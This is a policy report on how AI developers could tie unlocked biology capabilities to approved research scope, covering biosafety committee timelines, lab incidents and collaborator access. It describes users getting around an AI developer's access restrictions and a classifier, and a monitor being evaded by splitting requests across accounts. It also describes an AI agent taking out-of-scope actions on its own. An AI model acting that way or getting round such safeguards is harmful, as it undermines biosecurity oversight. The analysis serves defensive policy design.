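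How long an amendment takes depends heavily on who reviews it. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* for fiscal year 2024 lists seven amendments that went to the full IBC at the Bloomington campus, with a median turnaround of 39 days. The biosafety officer completed another 189, about 96% of the total, with a median of four days. The report does not state the unit, but the figures only make sense as days.

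The time a major amendment takes is also unpredictable. Indiana University reports that in fiscal year 2022, major amendments at its Bloomington campus took an average of 15 days in one quarter and 63 in the next. Its Indianapolis campus had quarterly averages of about 24 to 34 days in 2020.

Animal research committees also handle administrative changes faster than changes that need review. Washington University in St. Louis' *Fiscal Year 2023 IACUC Office Metrics* reports that administrative changes to animal protocols took an average of 1.8 days, while those that needed a designated reviewer or the full committee took 27 days. Other institutions may be slower, and many do not track their turnaround times. In a survey reported in Advarra's *Improving Study Activation Time for Gene Therapy Research*, 88% of respondents with an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) had no target for turnaround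 time and no performance measures. Advarra sells review services, so it has an interest in that finding.

Some events require a report, either with an amendment or instead of one. A laboratory must immediately notify the federal program of a theft, loss, release or occupational exposure involving a select agent. For animal research, North Dakota State University's *Adverse Event Reporting* gives staff 48 hours to report a deviation from the protocol. The scientist must then request a protocol change if the committee decides that one would prevent a repeat. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *Institutional Biosafety Committee SOP 700 00 Post Approval Biosafety Monitoring* allows for an emergency committee session if there is a major biosafety hazard or a violation of the NIH Guidelines.

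### When planning takes minutes and approval takes weeks

An AI system can propose an experiment in minutes, and one user in Anthropic's report got a complete grant application in about an hour. At Indiana's median approval time of 39 days, a laboratory could draft dozens of plans before its institutional biosafety committee (IBC) approved the first. The laboratory work still has to wait for approval, but an IBC does not normally regulate planning, so the model would speed up the stage with the least oversight.

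Extra amendment requests could overload the committees. Bloomington's full committee dealt with seven amendments in a year, so if AI led ten laboratories to request one extra major amendment each, its amendment workload would more than double. A scientist who had a finished plan but had to wait a month for approval would also be more tempted to start without it.

A scientist has to describe a new experiment before the committee can approve it, so refusing all help until approval would leave the scientist without help on that description. A developer could let the model help with the amendment, including the reasons for the change, the likely hazards and the containment, at the level of detail available to the public. The model would provide restricted technical help only after approval. If the committee needed restricted details to judge the proposal, the biosafety officer could authorize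 help with that one application.

For minor changes, the developer could copy Notre Dame's approach and accept a biosafety officer's confirmation within days. It should not treat an amendment as approved just because the committee is slow. Otherwise a dishonest user could unlock new capabilities by submitting a form.

### Texas A&M, 2006–2008

On February 9, 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University was exposed to *Brucella*, then a select agent, while cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne bacteria. She was an experienced tuberculosis researcher who had come to help operate the chamber. According to 2007 testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, she was not authorized to work with *Brucella* and had no training specific to it. Her doctor first thought she had the flu. A state laboratory confirmed the infection on April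 16, 2006.

The university should have told CDC immediately but waited a year. In November 2006, GAO staff asked university officials, including all the key people who knew about the infection, whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. They did not disclose the infection.

The case came to light because the Sunshine Project, an Austin nonprofit that monitored biodefense research, requested records. The university reported the infection in April 2007, after the group's inquiry, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). CDC inspectors arrived that month and suspended the university's work with *Brucella* on April 20. On June 30, the agency extended the suspension to the university's work with all select agents. A CDC spokesman quoted in CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* said the agency had never suspended a laboratory's work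 so broadly.

A team of 18 investigators followed in July. CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) summarizes their findings. Some experiments, including work with *Brucella*, lacked federal approval. People without approval had access to select agents in at least seven instances, and three vials were missing.

In 2008 Texas A&M University agreed to pay $1 million to settle allegations by the HHS inspector general that it had violated select agent rules. The inspector general alleged that the responsible official had not applied for an amendment to the registration or obtained approval before researchers experimented with airborne agents. The allegations also included unapproved restricted experiments and unreported exposures. The university denied liability. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* reports that a spokesman for the inspector general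 called it the largest fine to date for select agent violations. He counted more than a dozen violations, each with a maximum fine of $500,000.

It is hard to say how much of this was neglect. University officials said they thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That might explain why they did not report three other workers' blood tests, which suggested contact with a different agent, though the university and CDC interpreted the results differently. But the state laboratory had confirmed the *Brucella* illness, so their explanation does not cover that case.

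GAO criticized CDC's inspectors for failing to notice the sick worker, the unauthorized experiments and the missing material during a routine inspection. The criticism is partly unfair if the inspection took place on February 22, 2006, the earlier of the two dates given in the testimony, because the worker had not yet fallen ill. GAO's broader complaint was that the system relied on laboratories to police themselves, although they had reasons to keep quiet, such as the risk of bad publicity and lost funding.

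The published allegations concern techniques, people and records more than organisms. Limiting an AI account only by agent would not have caught most of these problems. If the account had also listed approved activities, a request for help planning the airborne experiments might have shown, before anyone entered the laboratory, that the work went beyond what was approved, provided that someone outside the research group saw the alert.

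In 2009, a Wisconsin university paid $40,000 to settle allegations that it had done restricted experiments with a select agent without approval. According to the inspector general, the university disclosed the experiments itself and cooperated fully. Texas A&M's settlement was larger, but it faced many more allegations, so the two are not directly comparable. An AI developer could still reasonably treat laboratories that report themselves differently from those that don't.

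### How often research departs from its protocol

Many institutions check projects after approval, which is called post-approval monitoring. In its guidance *Post-approval Monitoring of Approved Animal Research Protocols*, AAALAC International, which accredits animal research programs, expects these checks to confirm that scientists are following the protocol and to identify unexpected outcomes. However, there are few published figures on how often researchers depart from approved protocols, and there appear to be none for biosafety protocols.

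*Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* found "surprisingly few studies" of outcomes such as whether researchers follow committees' decisions. Even large audits may not show whether they do. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has required its facilities to audit every active animal protocol once every three years, but the data described in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews* cover approvals, suspensions, continuing reviews and staff training. A project could pass on all of these even if its experiments had moved beyond what was approved.

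The most relevant biosafety figures come from *Analysis of compliance issues and influencing factors*, which covers 73 institutions and 128 moderate-containment laboratories in Lishui, China. About 84% of the institutions met the requirements for risk assessment, and 66% met those for documentation. These figures measure whether institutions followed general safety rules, not whether scientists kept to approved projects.

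Clinical research has more data, but the reported rates of violations depend on who checks and how they choose what to check. *A paired training curriculum and internal monitoring program for clinical research* reports major violations in at most 0.5% of the items checked across 23 studies. By contrast, *‘Screening audit’ as a quality assurance tool* describes audits of 29 protocols that had already shown problems or whose investigators had not responded to an earlier check. Reviewers found critical or major noncompliance in 62% of these protocols.

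Self-reports can mislead too. Jalgaonkar, Bhide and colleagues (2016), in *An Audit of Protocol Deviations Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee*, counted 447 deviations reported to a hospital committee in India. Of these, 402 came from drug company studies and almost none from studies that investigators had started themselves. Drug companies probably monitored their studies more closely, though the investigators may instead have followed their protocols unusually well. An AI developer should therefore be cautious about an institution that never reports drift.

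Without knowing how often biology research moves beyond what was approved, a developer can't tell whether a scope check that flags 1% of requests is flagging too many or too few. The developer could get a first estimate by asking a few institutions to compare a random sample of AI sessions with the protocols approved for that work.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's misuse report from September 2026 describes five cases in which scientists used its models for research that could support biological weapons development:

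- A grant application proposed making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity.
- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
- A user drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application.
- A researcher built a catalog of venom molecules and a system to optimize them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national research program.

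The subject matter drew Anthropic's attention in combination with the users' hidden identities and their links to state programs or, in the first case, a military institute. In each case, the users were also getting around the company's restrictions on where it offers its models.

The models helped some projects more than others. The safeguards confined the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged to have given limited, mostly clerical help. The venom and toxin projects went ahead largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed the relevant classifier to keep novices from making known weapons. Both projects had therapeutic aims, but the venom catalog also covered molecules that could cause paralysis. Someone could change the purpose of such a project without changing many of the questions they asked the model.

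Anthropic banned the accounts and used its findings to improve its safeguards. In the first case it also informed other affected AI companies and government authorities, but the service's operator regained access within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of people and institutions, partly because naming them could put them in danger.

That decision makes the account difficult to check. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, although the critic is anonymous and offers no contrary evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* relies on the company's report for its account of the cases. Anthropic also sells the kind of vetted access that its report recommends. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says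 it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* raises the separate concern that strict safeguards may also block legitimate research.

The cases are better evidence of concealment than of research drifting beyond its approved scope. Anthropic does not describe any of these users as members of a trusted access program, so they had no scope statement to depart from.

### Responses to drift

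A developer can respond in at least five ways when research appears to have moved beyond what was approved. Each would affect honest and deceptive researchers differently.

| Response | Honest researcher | Deceptive researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the user | Can clear up a misunderstanding in minutes | Can give a prepared answer, but it goes on record |
| Notice to the institution | Gets help with a missing amendment | Faces scrutiny, unless the institution is involved |
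| Temporary return to default safeguards | Loses some help while the committee decides | Gets no new restricted answers but keeps the old ones |
| Amended scope statement | Gets help with the new work | Can try to widen the scope in small steps |
| Revocation | Loses all extra help, perhaps over a mistake | Loses access, but may try to return under another name |

When the possible harm is low, the best first step is to ask the scientist why the work has gone beyond what was approved. Asking takes little effort, and a scientist who has forgotten to file an amendment will usually say so. A false answer could also breach a contract with terms like OpenAI's. But the developer should not release high-risk help based on the answer alone, since even a sincere scientist may not know what the project is for.

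The developer should notify the institution's biosafety office, not only the principal investigator, who may be responsible for taking the research beyond what was approved. The office can compare the request with the protocol and visit the laboratory, though offices will vary in their ability to act. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of US institutions, respondents indicated that larger biosafety and biosecurity teams had more effective ways to report noncompliance. The Texas A&M case also shows that an institution may know about a problem and not report it, so for serious cases the developer would need a contact outside the institution.

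Default safeguards should at first return only for the disputed work. If the diagnostic laboratory asks about a second pathogen, it can keep the extra help with the first while the committee decides. CDC did something similar at Texas A&M, where it halted the *Brucella* work before suspending everything else. Stopping all the extra help during a 39-day review would punish an honest laboratory for asking a question, and its staff might stop describing their work openly.

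If a strain turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the laboratory may urgently need advice on containment, exposure and reporting. Every scope statement should allow the model to give this advice, even while it refuses to help continue the experiment.

When legitimate work moves beyond its scope statement, the statement is normally amended, but a series of small amendments can add up to a large change. Reviewers should therefore compare each request with the original project as well as the latest version. In a 2018 survey by COGR, an association of US research institutions, a few respondents doubted that amendments would accurately reflect the current animal protocol. A developer could ask for a new description of the whole project after several amendments.

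Revocation makes sense after deliberate deception or repeated refusal to correct a problem. It would probably work better in a trusted access program than it did in Anthropic's first case, because a banned user would need a new verified identity and an institution willing to vouch for it to regain access. For honest mistakes, UC Davis' *Post Approval Monitoring Program* is a better model. Its reviewers record deviations from animal protocols, set deadlines for correcting them and treat the process as educational. If the AI developer took a similar approach, scientists would have less reason to hide their mistakes.

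### Scope statements too broad to violate

These responses only work if the scope statement is narrow enough for research to fall outside it. The wait for amendments gives laboratories another reason to word their applications broadly. A laboratory approved for "research on infectious diseases" would have almost nothing to amend or report, so the developer would learn little from its clean record.

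An honest laboratory that works on several pathogens may word its application broadly because it needs help with all of them. Broad wording also benefits a deceptive researcher, so a developer can't judge an applicant's honesty by how much the application covers.

The developer could require an approval or another reason for each organism and each risky activity on the list. It could also remove entries unused for six months, as long as the laboratory could restore them quickly. A laboratory that insisted on a very broad scope could still have one, but with closer monitoring and fewer unlocked capabilities. These measures would discourage long lists, as security duties discourage long select agent registrations.

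Changes also have to be quick to approve, so that laboratories are willing to submit narrow applications. A laboratory would lose little by listing only its current work if low-risk changes took four days, as they typically did with Indiana's biosafety officer. If every change took 39 days, most applicants would ask for as much as possible at the start, and the developer would probably accept broad applications to avoid a backlog.

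### Whether the AI should suggest out-of-scope steps

The model, rather than the scientist, may be the first to propose unapproved work. Suppose the diagnostic laboratory asks what to do next, and the model suggests altering the bacterium to learn which changes prevent the test from detecting it. The idea may be scientifically useful, but it is outside the protocol and could lead to one of the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy. A busy scientist might assume that a model with access to the scope statement would suggest only permitted work.

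An AI that refused to mention anything outside the approved scope would be too strict. The best next step might be a safer one, such as replacing the registered bacterium with a harmless relative that isn't in the scope statement. Scientists also can't request an amendment for an experiment they haven't thought of.

For ordinary steps, the model could describe the idea in general terms, warn that it appears to need an amendment, and withhold restricted details until the amendment is approved. It should not volunteer experiments that could lead to any of the seven outcomes. If the scientist raises one, the model can direct her to the institution's review process.

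AI agents need a firmer limit because they can act on their own suggestions. An agent analyzing test results could decide it needs data on a second pathogen, search for it and begin designing an experiment before the scientist returns. The developer should make the agent stop and ask for approval before the first out-of-scope action that requires an unlocked capability. The scientist's agreement would not be enough, because she can't extend her own protocol.

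## How could collaborators outside the project be handled?

Few projects involve only the people named in the original protocol. Over two years, the diagnostic laboratory might hire a technician, host a visiting student, work with a vaccine group at another university, pay a contract laboratory to test samples, and compare strains with a scientist abroad. For each person involved, an AI developer has to decide whether they may query the model, whether they may read its answers, and who is responsible for any misuse. A person can need one kind of access without the other. For example, a technician at the contract laboratory may have to read one set of instructions but never need an account.

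Two existing systems deal with similar problems. The select agent rules control who may handle a pathogen, and NIH controls who may use sensitive human genetic data.

### Personal approval and transfer of select agents

The select agent rules have separate procedures for people and material. Each person with access must hold a federal clearance, which does not automatically extend to other laboratories. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, an approved scientist who wants to work elsewhere can ask the select agent program, through the responsible official at their home institution, to share their status with the host for a set period. If the home institution then ends the scientist's access, its responsible official must tell the host immediately.

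The government can speed up a security check for good cause. The regulation's examples include emergencies and "a short term visit by a prominent researcher", so a visiting student would probably wait longer. The student can't avoid the wait by working under supervision, because the full regulation on eCFR requires a continuous escort for unapproved people who might be able to reach an agent and limits them to work unrelated to the agents, such as cleaning or repairs.

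Material can normally go only to a laboratory registered for the agent. Each shipment needs advance authorization, and an approved person must package it. If the package has not arrived within 48 hours of the expected time, the recipient must notify the Federal Select Agent Program immediately. The program's *Transfer Guidance* requires the authorization form even for transfers between two registered institutions. When an agent moves between two groups under the same registration, the institution itself supervises the move and keeps chain-of-custody documents.

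An AI developer could copy the rule on people fairly directly by checking each person before they use an unlocked capability. The transfer rule is harder to copy because a scientist can email an answer to a colleague in seconds, and the developer would not know.

### NIH's controlled-access genomic data

NIH's system is a closer precedent because it controls information. Large collections of human genomic data can reveal private facts about study participants, so NIH releases them only to scientists who apply. NIH's Data Use Certification Agreement sets the terms, and the current version applies to anyone who has used the data since January 25, 2025.

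The principal investigator applies with a research use statement, which describes the planned research in one or two paragraphs. The applicant must be a permanent employee at roughly the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist, and an official who can bind the institution must also sign. An NIH committee then decides. Approval lasts one year and covers only the project in the statement. Changing the project requires an amendment, and using the data for a new purpose requires a new application.

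NIH posts the investigator's name, institution and research use statement online. A potential collaborator can therefore look up what an approval covers, which isn't possible with a select agent registration.

The approval covers trainees, employees and contractors who work on the project under the direct oversight of the investigator or other senior staff named in the application, and NIH does not vet them individually. Outside collaborators have to apply separately through their own institutions, using the same project title and research use statement so that NIH can see the applications describe a single project. Once NIH has approved all the applications, the collaborators may send the data securely to one another, and each institution is responsible for its own staff.

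If someone shares data without authorization, the institution and the investigator must notify NIH within 24 hours of identifying the incident, then send a detailed report within three business days. An investigator who changes jobs has to close the project before leaving and apply again from the new institution.

The system was built mainly to protect research participants, although NIH can also reject a project that could seriously harm national security. It does not cover pathogen genomes, and a replacement policy NIH proposed in the Federal Register (2025) would exclude research that involves only non-human data. NIH also knows exactly which files it is releasing, while an AI developer can't list in advance the answers a project will need.

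### Five kinds of collaborator

A developer could combine the two precedents, with NIH's approach as the default and individual checks for the riskiest capabilities. The result might look like this:

| Collaborator | Who may query the model | Who may read its answers | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory member | The member, once the institution adds them to the scope statement | The member, for assigned projects | The principal investigator and the institution |
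| Visiting student | The student, through a guest account that ends with the visit | The student, for the host's project | The host |
| Partner at another institution | The partner, through their own institution | Everyone approved for the joint project | Each institution, for its own staff |
| Contract laboratory | Usually only the client | The contractor, for the instructions the job requires | The client, and the contractor for its own staff |
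| Foreign collaborator | The collaborator, after vetting and a check of US restrictions | Only people who have passed the same checks | The home institution and the US partner |

A new laboratory member is the simplest case because they already have a supervisor. Anthropic lets a verified principal investigator add laboratory members to its team plan for scientists, though that plan does not unlock its most capable models for biology. A developer could let investigators add members in the same way for ordinary unlocked capabilities, and check each member individually for riskier ones. The developer could not rely on a grant's staff list, because the July 2026 policy defines "key personnel" as people who make a substantive, measurable contribution, which might exclude a technician who runs routine tests.

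Laboratories also have to remove access when people no longer need it. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* advises researchers to review access whenever someone joins, leaves or changes roles. Departures are easier to overlook than arrivals because someone who has left has no reason to ask for their account to be closed.

A visiting student may already have an account at their home university with a different scope. The host should create a guest account that covers only the host's protocol, and the home university should have to report any loss of access, as the select agent rules require for visiting scientists. A student learns the same things by watching a supervisor use the AI as by using it directly, so the supervisor should not ask for anything on the student's behalf that the guest account does not allow.

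NIH's rule works well for a partner at another institution because the partner's own university, unlike the diagnostic laboratory, can confirm who the person is and take action if something goes wrong. The rule is harder on a small college with no biosafety committee or trusted access agreement. Its scientists might have to join as guests of the larger institution, which would then be responsible for people it does not employ.

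The access a contract laboratory needs depends on its role. Under NIH's terms, the investigator must describe a contractor's services in the research use statement and bind the contractor's staff to the rules by contract. Scientific collaborators outside the investigator's institution, including contractors, must submit their own applications. By the same logic, a company that runs a finished test on coded samples needs written instructions but no access to the model. A company that helps design the study is a collaborator and should have its own account.

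A contract laboratory may serve dozens of clients, so a single account for all their projects could have a broader scope than any one client's. The laboratory should keep a separate workspace for each client, which would also keep each client's research confidential from the others.

### Foreign collaborators under the July 2026 policy

The US government's July 2026 policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in a "country of concern", and for research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Officials had until November 17, 2026, to draw up the lists, which they must review at least once a year. They are to publish the lists "as appropriate", so some entries might stay confidential.

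Other foreign research is eligible for funding, with conditions. If a project could reasonably threaten public health, safety, or economic or national security, and would take place in a country with inadequate oversight, the agency must first assess the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work. Investigators must name their foreign collaborators and any research planned abroad. Agencies check those names and any later changes. For projects with gain-of-function potential, the principal investigator must also ensure proper training and oversight of collaborators.

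Location matters more for outside collaborators than in the other cases. The funding ban on individuals of concern applies to research outside the United States, so it would not by itself cover a listed scientist working in an American laboratory. Other rules might, such as export controls, which the policy leaves in force and which can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Because an AI account can be used from anywhere, a scope statement for an international project should record where each person works.

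The ban on work with entities of concern covers purely computational research, so a US laboratory could lose federal funding for a project even if its foreign partner only used an AI model to analyze sequences.

Restrictions can apply even when the partner receives no US money. NIH (2025) ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and applied this to unfunded collaborations as well.

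These are conditions on funding and don't cover whom an AI company should admit. A developer could adopt the government's lists, but that would exclude some scientists because of where they work rather than anything they had done. The policy will make some information easier to get. The law firm writing on Mondaq expects it to affect foreign collaborators, research sites, key personnel and transfers of material, so US laboratories will need to keep records on these. For security standards, a developer could follow NIH, which lets foreign users of its controlled data meet an international standard if they can't meet the US one.

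A developer would need to repeat any check of a foreign partner. The US government added WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese company that does contract research for American drug makers, to a list of Chinese military companies on June 8, 2026. A court granted a preliminary injunction on August 7, and the government removed the company but kept the option to relist it, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). A developer that checked its users' contractors once a year could have missed both changes. A separate list of "biotechnology companies of concern" is due by December 18.

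### Two laboratories with one agent in common

Even when every collaborator is trustworthy, merging two scope statements can create permissions that nobody approved. Suppose laboratory A may do diagnostic work on agents 1 and 2, and laboratory B may do vaccine work on agents 2 and 3. They want to develop a test for agent 2 that can tell vaccinated people from infected ones. There are six possible combinations of agent and activity:

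| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics | Approved for A | Approved for A | Not approved |
| Vaccine work | Not approved | Approved for B | Approved for B |

The simplest software would combine the two lists of agents and the two lists of activities, then allow all six pairings. No one has approved two of them, vaccine work on agent 1 and diagnostics on agent 3. The error grows quickly with more partners. If ten laboratories each had approval for a different activity on a different agent, pooling the lists would allow 100 pairings when only ten had been approved.

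Pooling the approved pairs avoids this and allows four combinations. It still allows too much, because laboratory A's staff could get help with vaccine work on agent 3, which their own committee never considered and the joint project does not need. The strictest rule would require both laboratories to be approved for the same pair, but it would allow nothing here because they have no pair in common, even though both work on agent 2.

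The select agent transfer rule requires the recipient to be registered for the agent, but it doesn't require the two laboratories to do the same kind of work. Laboratory A could therefore send laboratory B agent 2 but not agent 1. NIH would instead have both laboratories apply for the joint project, describing it in the same words.

However the developer handles outside collaborators, the scope statement should pair each agent with the activities approved for it. If agents and activities are listed separately, an agent can be mistakenly treated as approved for an activity that was approved only for another agent. This can happen even within one laboratory if it has two protocols.

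The laboratories could then organize their access in three ways:

| Arrangement | Laboratory A's staff may ask about | Laboratory B's staff may ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Diagnostics on agents 1 and 2 | Vaccine work on agents 2 and 3 |
| One B scientist as A's sponsored guest | The same as with separate accounts | The same, plus diagnostics on agent 2 for the guest |
| Jointly approved protocol | Both activities on agent 2 within the joint project | Both activities on agent 2 within the joint project |

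Separate accounts need no new approval, so work can start at once. Laboratory A can design the test while Laboratory B explains what its vaccine contains. Questions that belong to both fields are harder, such as whether to change the vaccine so that the test can recognize it. The scientists would have to split such a question between two accounts, which can look to an automated monitor like an attempt to evade the safeguards.

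A sponsored guest can ask about both sides of the problem. Laboratory A should limit her to agent 2, since the project needs nothing on agent 1. She can still reach three approved pairs through two accounts, and a monitor that examines each account separately would miss how she combined them. The developer should link the same person's accounts, but it can't if the laboratories use different AI companies. The developer's terms may also rule out guests. OpenAI, for example, restricts GPT‑Rosalind to authorized personnel and internal work.

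A jointly approved protocol fits the project best. It covers agent 2 but not the other two. It also gives each laboratory help with an activity that laboratory was not previously approved for, so both institutions' committees should review it. At the pace of Indiana University's full committee, the laboratories would wait more than a month, which is reasonable for a project of several years. For a shorter project, separate accounts will usually be enough, with a guest account for any visiting scientist.

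### Shared logins and platforms

All of these arrangements fail if several people use one login. The developer can't tell whether a request came from the approved scientist or a visiting student, and a change in the pattern of questions may only mean that someone else is typing. The select agent rules forbid approved people from sharing their keycards or passwords, and Stony Brook University similarly advises researchers not to share their credentials for NIH data.

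Laboratories often share accounts to save money or time, so a rule against sharing may not be enough to stop them. Anthropic's team plan for scientists removes the financial reason by making standard seats free for a year. A program for unlocked capabilities could also offer free seats, and could require a physical security key, which is harder to share than a password. A developer should not be quick to treat shared logins as misuse. If a laboratory lends a password to a new technician for a week, it has broken the rules, but the solution is to give the technician an account.

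Platforms create the same problem on a larger scale. A company might build an AI assistant into an electronic laboratory notebook and send every customer's requests through its own account with the model's developer. The developer would see a single customer asking about hundreds of projects, so a scope check would be useless. One dishonest user could hide among thousands of honest ones, much as dozens of life scientists reached Anthropic's models through one service.

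NIH partly addresses this by making outside computing systems part of a project's approval. If researchers want to use a cloud provider or another outside system, their application may require a statement that names the provider and its security standard and explains how the provider will help carry out the approved research. An AI developer could require the same statement and have the provider attach a user identifier and a project identifier to each request. The user identifier could be a code instead of a name, provided it stayed the same over time. Requests without an identifier would get the default safeguards.

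The developer would still depend on the platform to label requests honestly. The developer could check the labels by asking institutions to confirm a sample of users, and could refuse to offer the riskiest capabilities through any platform.

### Saved answers

Scientists paste a model's answers into notebooks, draft papers and emails. Account limits can't remove those copies, and collaborators may read them years after the project has ended.

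A contract can cover more than the original data. NIH's terms also apply to "data derivatives", such as datasets that researchers produce from it. When a project closes, the institution must destroy every copy, including those in the cloud, except for the encrypted minimum it needs to satisfy record-keeping rules and support its published results. It may not use that copy to answer new research questions. NIH encourages scientists to publish their findings and does not restrict commercial products that come from the knowledge they gained.

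An AI developer could similarly require that detailed answers from an unlocked capability stay within the approved group, while letting the laboratory publish its experimental results as usual. Enforcement would be weaker than it is for NIH, because someone can rewrite an AI answer in a few minutes and leave no sign of where it came from, whereas a stolen genome file is recognizable if it turns up elsewhere.

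Permission to read past conversations should be separate from permission to query, so that a guest who joins laboratory A's workspace for agent 2 does not also see two years of conversations about agent 1. The system could log downloads and remove collaborators' access to old conversations when they leave. If laboratory B pasted one of A's answers about agent 1 into its own account, the scope check should treat the text as a request about agent 1 and block further work on it.

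A collaborator can still photograph a screen or remember what it showed. When deciding what to unlock, the developer should assume that an answer given to one member of a joint project may reach all the others. If one partner has not passed the checks for a high-risk capability, the safest choice is to keep that capability out of the shared project, even for members who can use it in their own laboratories.

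## Does the reduction in risk justify the cost?

Narrow access is probably justified for a few dangerous capabilities, but not for most of the help that developers unlock. It protects well against misuse of a stolen account, but poorly against an approved scientist who decides to cause harm. No one has measured how much misuse it would prevent or how much research it would delay, and much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to accept more risk of misuse or more risk of delay.

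### Three positions

The best argument for narrow access is that it could let developers offer more help. A developer that unlocks a capability for every vetted scientist has to plan for the least trustworthy of them, so it will tend to keep the most dangerous help blocked for everyone. If it unlocks the capability for one project, it has to trust only a few people with one organism. The high-risk grant that press accounts attribute to Anthropic offers more help in return for narrower access. Another reason to limit access is that a developer can't take back an answer once it has given it. No one has advocated the full proposal in print, though Bloomfield and colleagues recommend something similar for data.

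Broad access for vetted users has more support. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a test of 52 AI models, includes a category of requests that models should refuse to the public but permit for verified researchers. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard as an open consumer assistant. Neither paper proposes limiting access by organism.

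The history of the select agent rules supports this position. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, recounts that Harris used a forged letterhead to present his home as a laboratory, and that no law then prohibited him from acquiring the bacteria. The supplier shipped the vials and became suspicious only when he called to complain about the delay. Checking that the laboratory existed would have stopped him, without anyone deciding which organisms he could study. Supporters of broad access can add that research is unpredictable and that monitoring can catch misuse without requiring scientists to predict what they will need to ask.

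People who want fewer restrictions argue that the limits burden research to prevent a largely hypothetical danger. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on a blog by an anonymous biologist, argues that all technology has harmful uses and that whoever wants controls must show that a particular technology is unusually dangerous. The writer adds that outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's biological risk tests, and that Chinese models would limit the effect of any US rule to a delay of less than a year. The post is a polemic with a commercial sponsor, but these points don't depend on who makes them. If a freely available model offered the same help, limits on accounts would burden honest users while barely hindering people who intend harm.

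Academic support for this position is older. *Bioterrorism*, a 2011 editorial by Imperiale and Casadevall in the journal *mBio*, called the existing oversight of life science research "functional and robust". Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere and her co-authors reviewed studies of AI and biological risk, found many of them speculative or methodologically immature, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Anthropic has since found that Fable 5, a much more capable model, could give significant uplift, so that review can't settle the question now. But the biologist's complaint still applies, because outsiders have to take Anthropic's finding largely on trust.

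### Four threats

The three positions would deal with the main threats differently.

| Threat | Narrow access | Broad access with monitoring | Fewer restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | Thief gets extra help with one project | Thief gets extra help with every agent until someone notices | Thief gains little, because the public has the same help |
| Curious user | System refuses or asks for a reason | Model answers, and a reviewer may ask later | Model answers |
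| Careless laboratory | May reveal an unapproved plan before the work starts | May reveal it afterwards | Depends on the laboratory's other oversight |
| Determined insider | Little protection if the misuse resembles approved work | May find a pattern if the records go back far enough | Depends on the laboratory's other oversight |

Narrow access helps most when an account is stolen. If a program's accounts were spread evenly over 20 agents, a thief who stole one at random would have a one in 20 chance of getting help with the agent he wanted. The agent limit would protect less against a careful thief, who could choose which laboratory to target from the public minutes of institutional biosafety committees, which name investigators and many of their agents. The project limit would then matter more, because the diagnostic laboratory's account would still give him help only with a diagnostic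 test. A physical security key would make theft harder under any of the three arrangements and would burden the scientist less.

After reading about an outbreak, a vetted scientist might ask out of curiosity how an unfamiliar virus evades immunity. She has no plan to hurt anyone, so the main danger is that someone else later gets a detailed answer from her notes. For most questions this risk is small, and a follow-up from a reviewer would be enough. A refusal makes sense only when almost anyone could do harm with the answer.

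Most recorded incidents resulted from carelessness. Morse cites a review of the 727 incident reports that laboratories filed with the select agent program from 2004 to 2010. The review found 639 reports of releases, 88 of losses and none of theft, although a skilled theft might go undetected. An AI scope check could detect a plan for an unapproved experiment, but it could not prevent an accident like the Texas A&M infection.

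### The 2001 anthrax letters

The best-known case of a suspected insider began weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, had acted alone, and it closed the case in February 2010. Ivins had worked at the institute for 30 years (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018, *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*). He controlled a flask of spores, labeled RMR-1029, that investigators considered the source of the spores in the letters. He maintained his innocence until his suicide in 2008 (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011, *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*), and no court ever tested the case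 against him.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that the link between the letters and the flask was "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, a possibility that investigators had not rigorously explored. The flask also could not have been the immediate source, because someone would have had to grow more bacteria from it and purify the spores. The committee did not review the rest of the criminal evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt, and the Associated Press (2011) reported that it "didn't contradict the FBI's conclusion".

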